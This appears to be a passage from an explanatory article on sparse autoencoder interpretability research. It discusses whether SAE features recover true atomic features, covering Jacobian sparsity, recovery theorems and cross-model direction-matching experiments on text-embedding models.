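A measure based on computation better separates trained transformers from re-initialized ones. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) examined the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each SAE feature entering part of a network affects each feature leaving it. The Jacobian was always substantially sparser for trained transformers, even with ordinary SAEs. This suggests that SAE features align with the model's computation better than chance, which is a much weaker property than recovering the dictionary.

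### The case for atomic features

The strongest positive evidence comes from *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, which assumes that every activation is exactly a sparse, nonnegative combination of fixed atoms. If every set of k atoms also occurs with enough variation, and the dictionaries satisfy a lower RIP bound, then any smaller dictionary that fits exactly must sometimes use at least 2k atoms. With m = 65,536 atoms and k = 64, there are about 10²¹⁹ sets of k atoms, so the variation condition has to be about all the texts someone could write, and no corpus could confirm it.

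A second theorem explains how SAEs could differ even if there is a real set of atoms. Suppose an SAE has m units, which is fewer than the number of atoms, and has the right k and a reconstruction error within a constant factor of the best possible. If no atom almost always appears with another, the SAE must recover every atom whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all atoms outside the m most common. Larger SAEs should therefore keep the common atoms and add rarer ones.

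The number of atoms that the theorem guarantees an SAE will recover can be small. If an atom's frequency is inversely proportional to the square of its rank and the constant is one, an SAE with 65,536 units is guaranteed to recover only about 256. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank itself, as in Zipf's law for words, the theorem guarantees none once the model has about three times as many atoms as the SAE has units. The researchers found much better recovery in simulations.

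Tests of the theory used two text-embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 units had a match (cosine similarity of at least 0.7) in all five larger SAEs, which had up to 131,072 units. Chance can't explain this, since the best of 131,072 random directions in 3,072 dimensions would have a similarity below 0.1. Pairs of SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. For principal components, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero. The largest SAEs were best at detecting both general and specific categories in three sets of labelled hierarchies (word prefixes, places and species).

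These results suggest that SAE features are not mostly accidents of training. They are consistent with the finding that common features are more stable than rare ones, and with the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose saw among the rest. They are weaker evidence that the shared directions are atoms. Principal components are a weak baseline, because they must be perpendicular and depend heavily on the data's overall covariance. SAEs of different sizes could also tend to learn the same mixtures of features that often appear together. One unit in the 4,096-unit Gemini SAE responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise, and only a larger SAE had separate features for them.

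Embeddings summarize whole texts, whereas most SAE research uses activations at individual tokens inside a model. The paper proposes repeating the tests on those internal activations.
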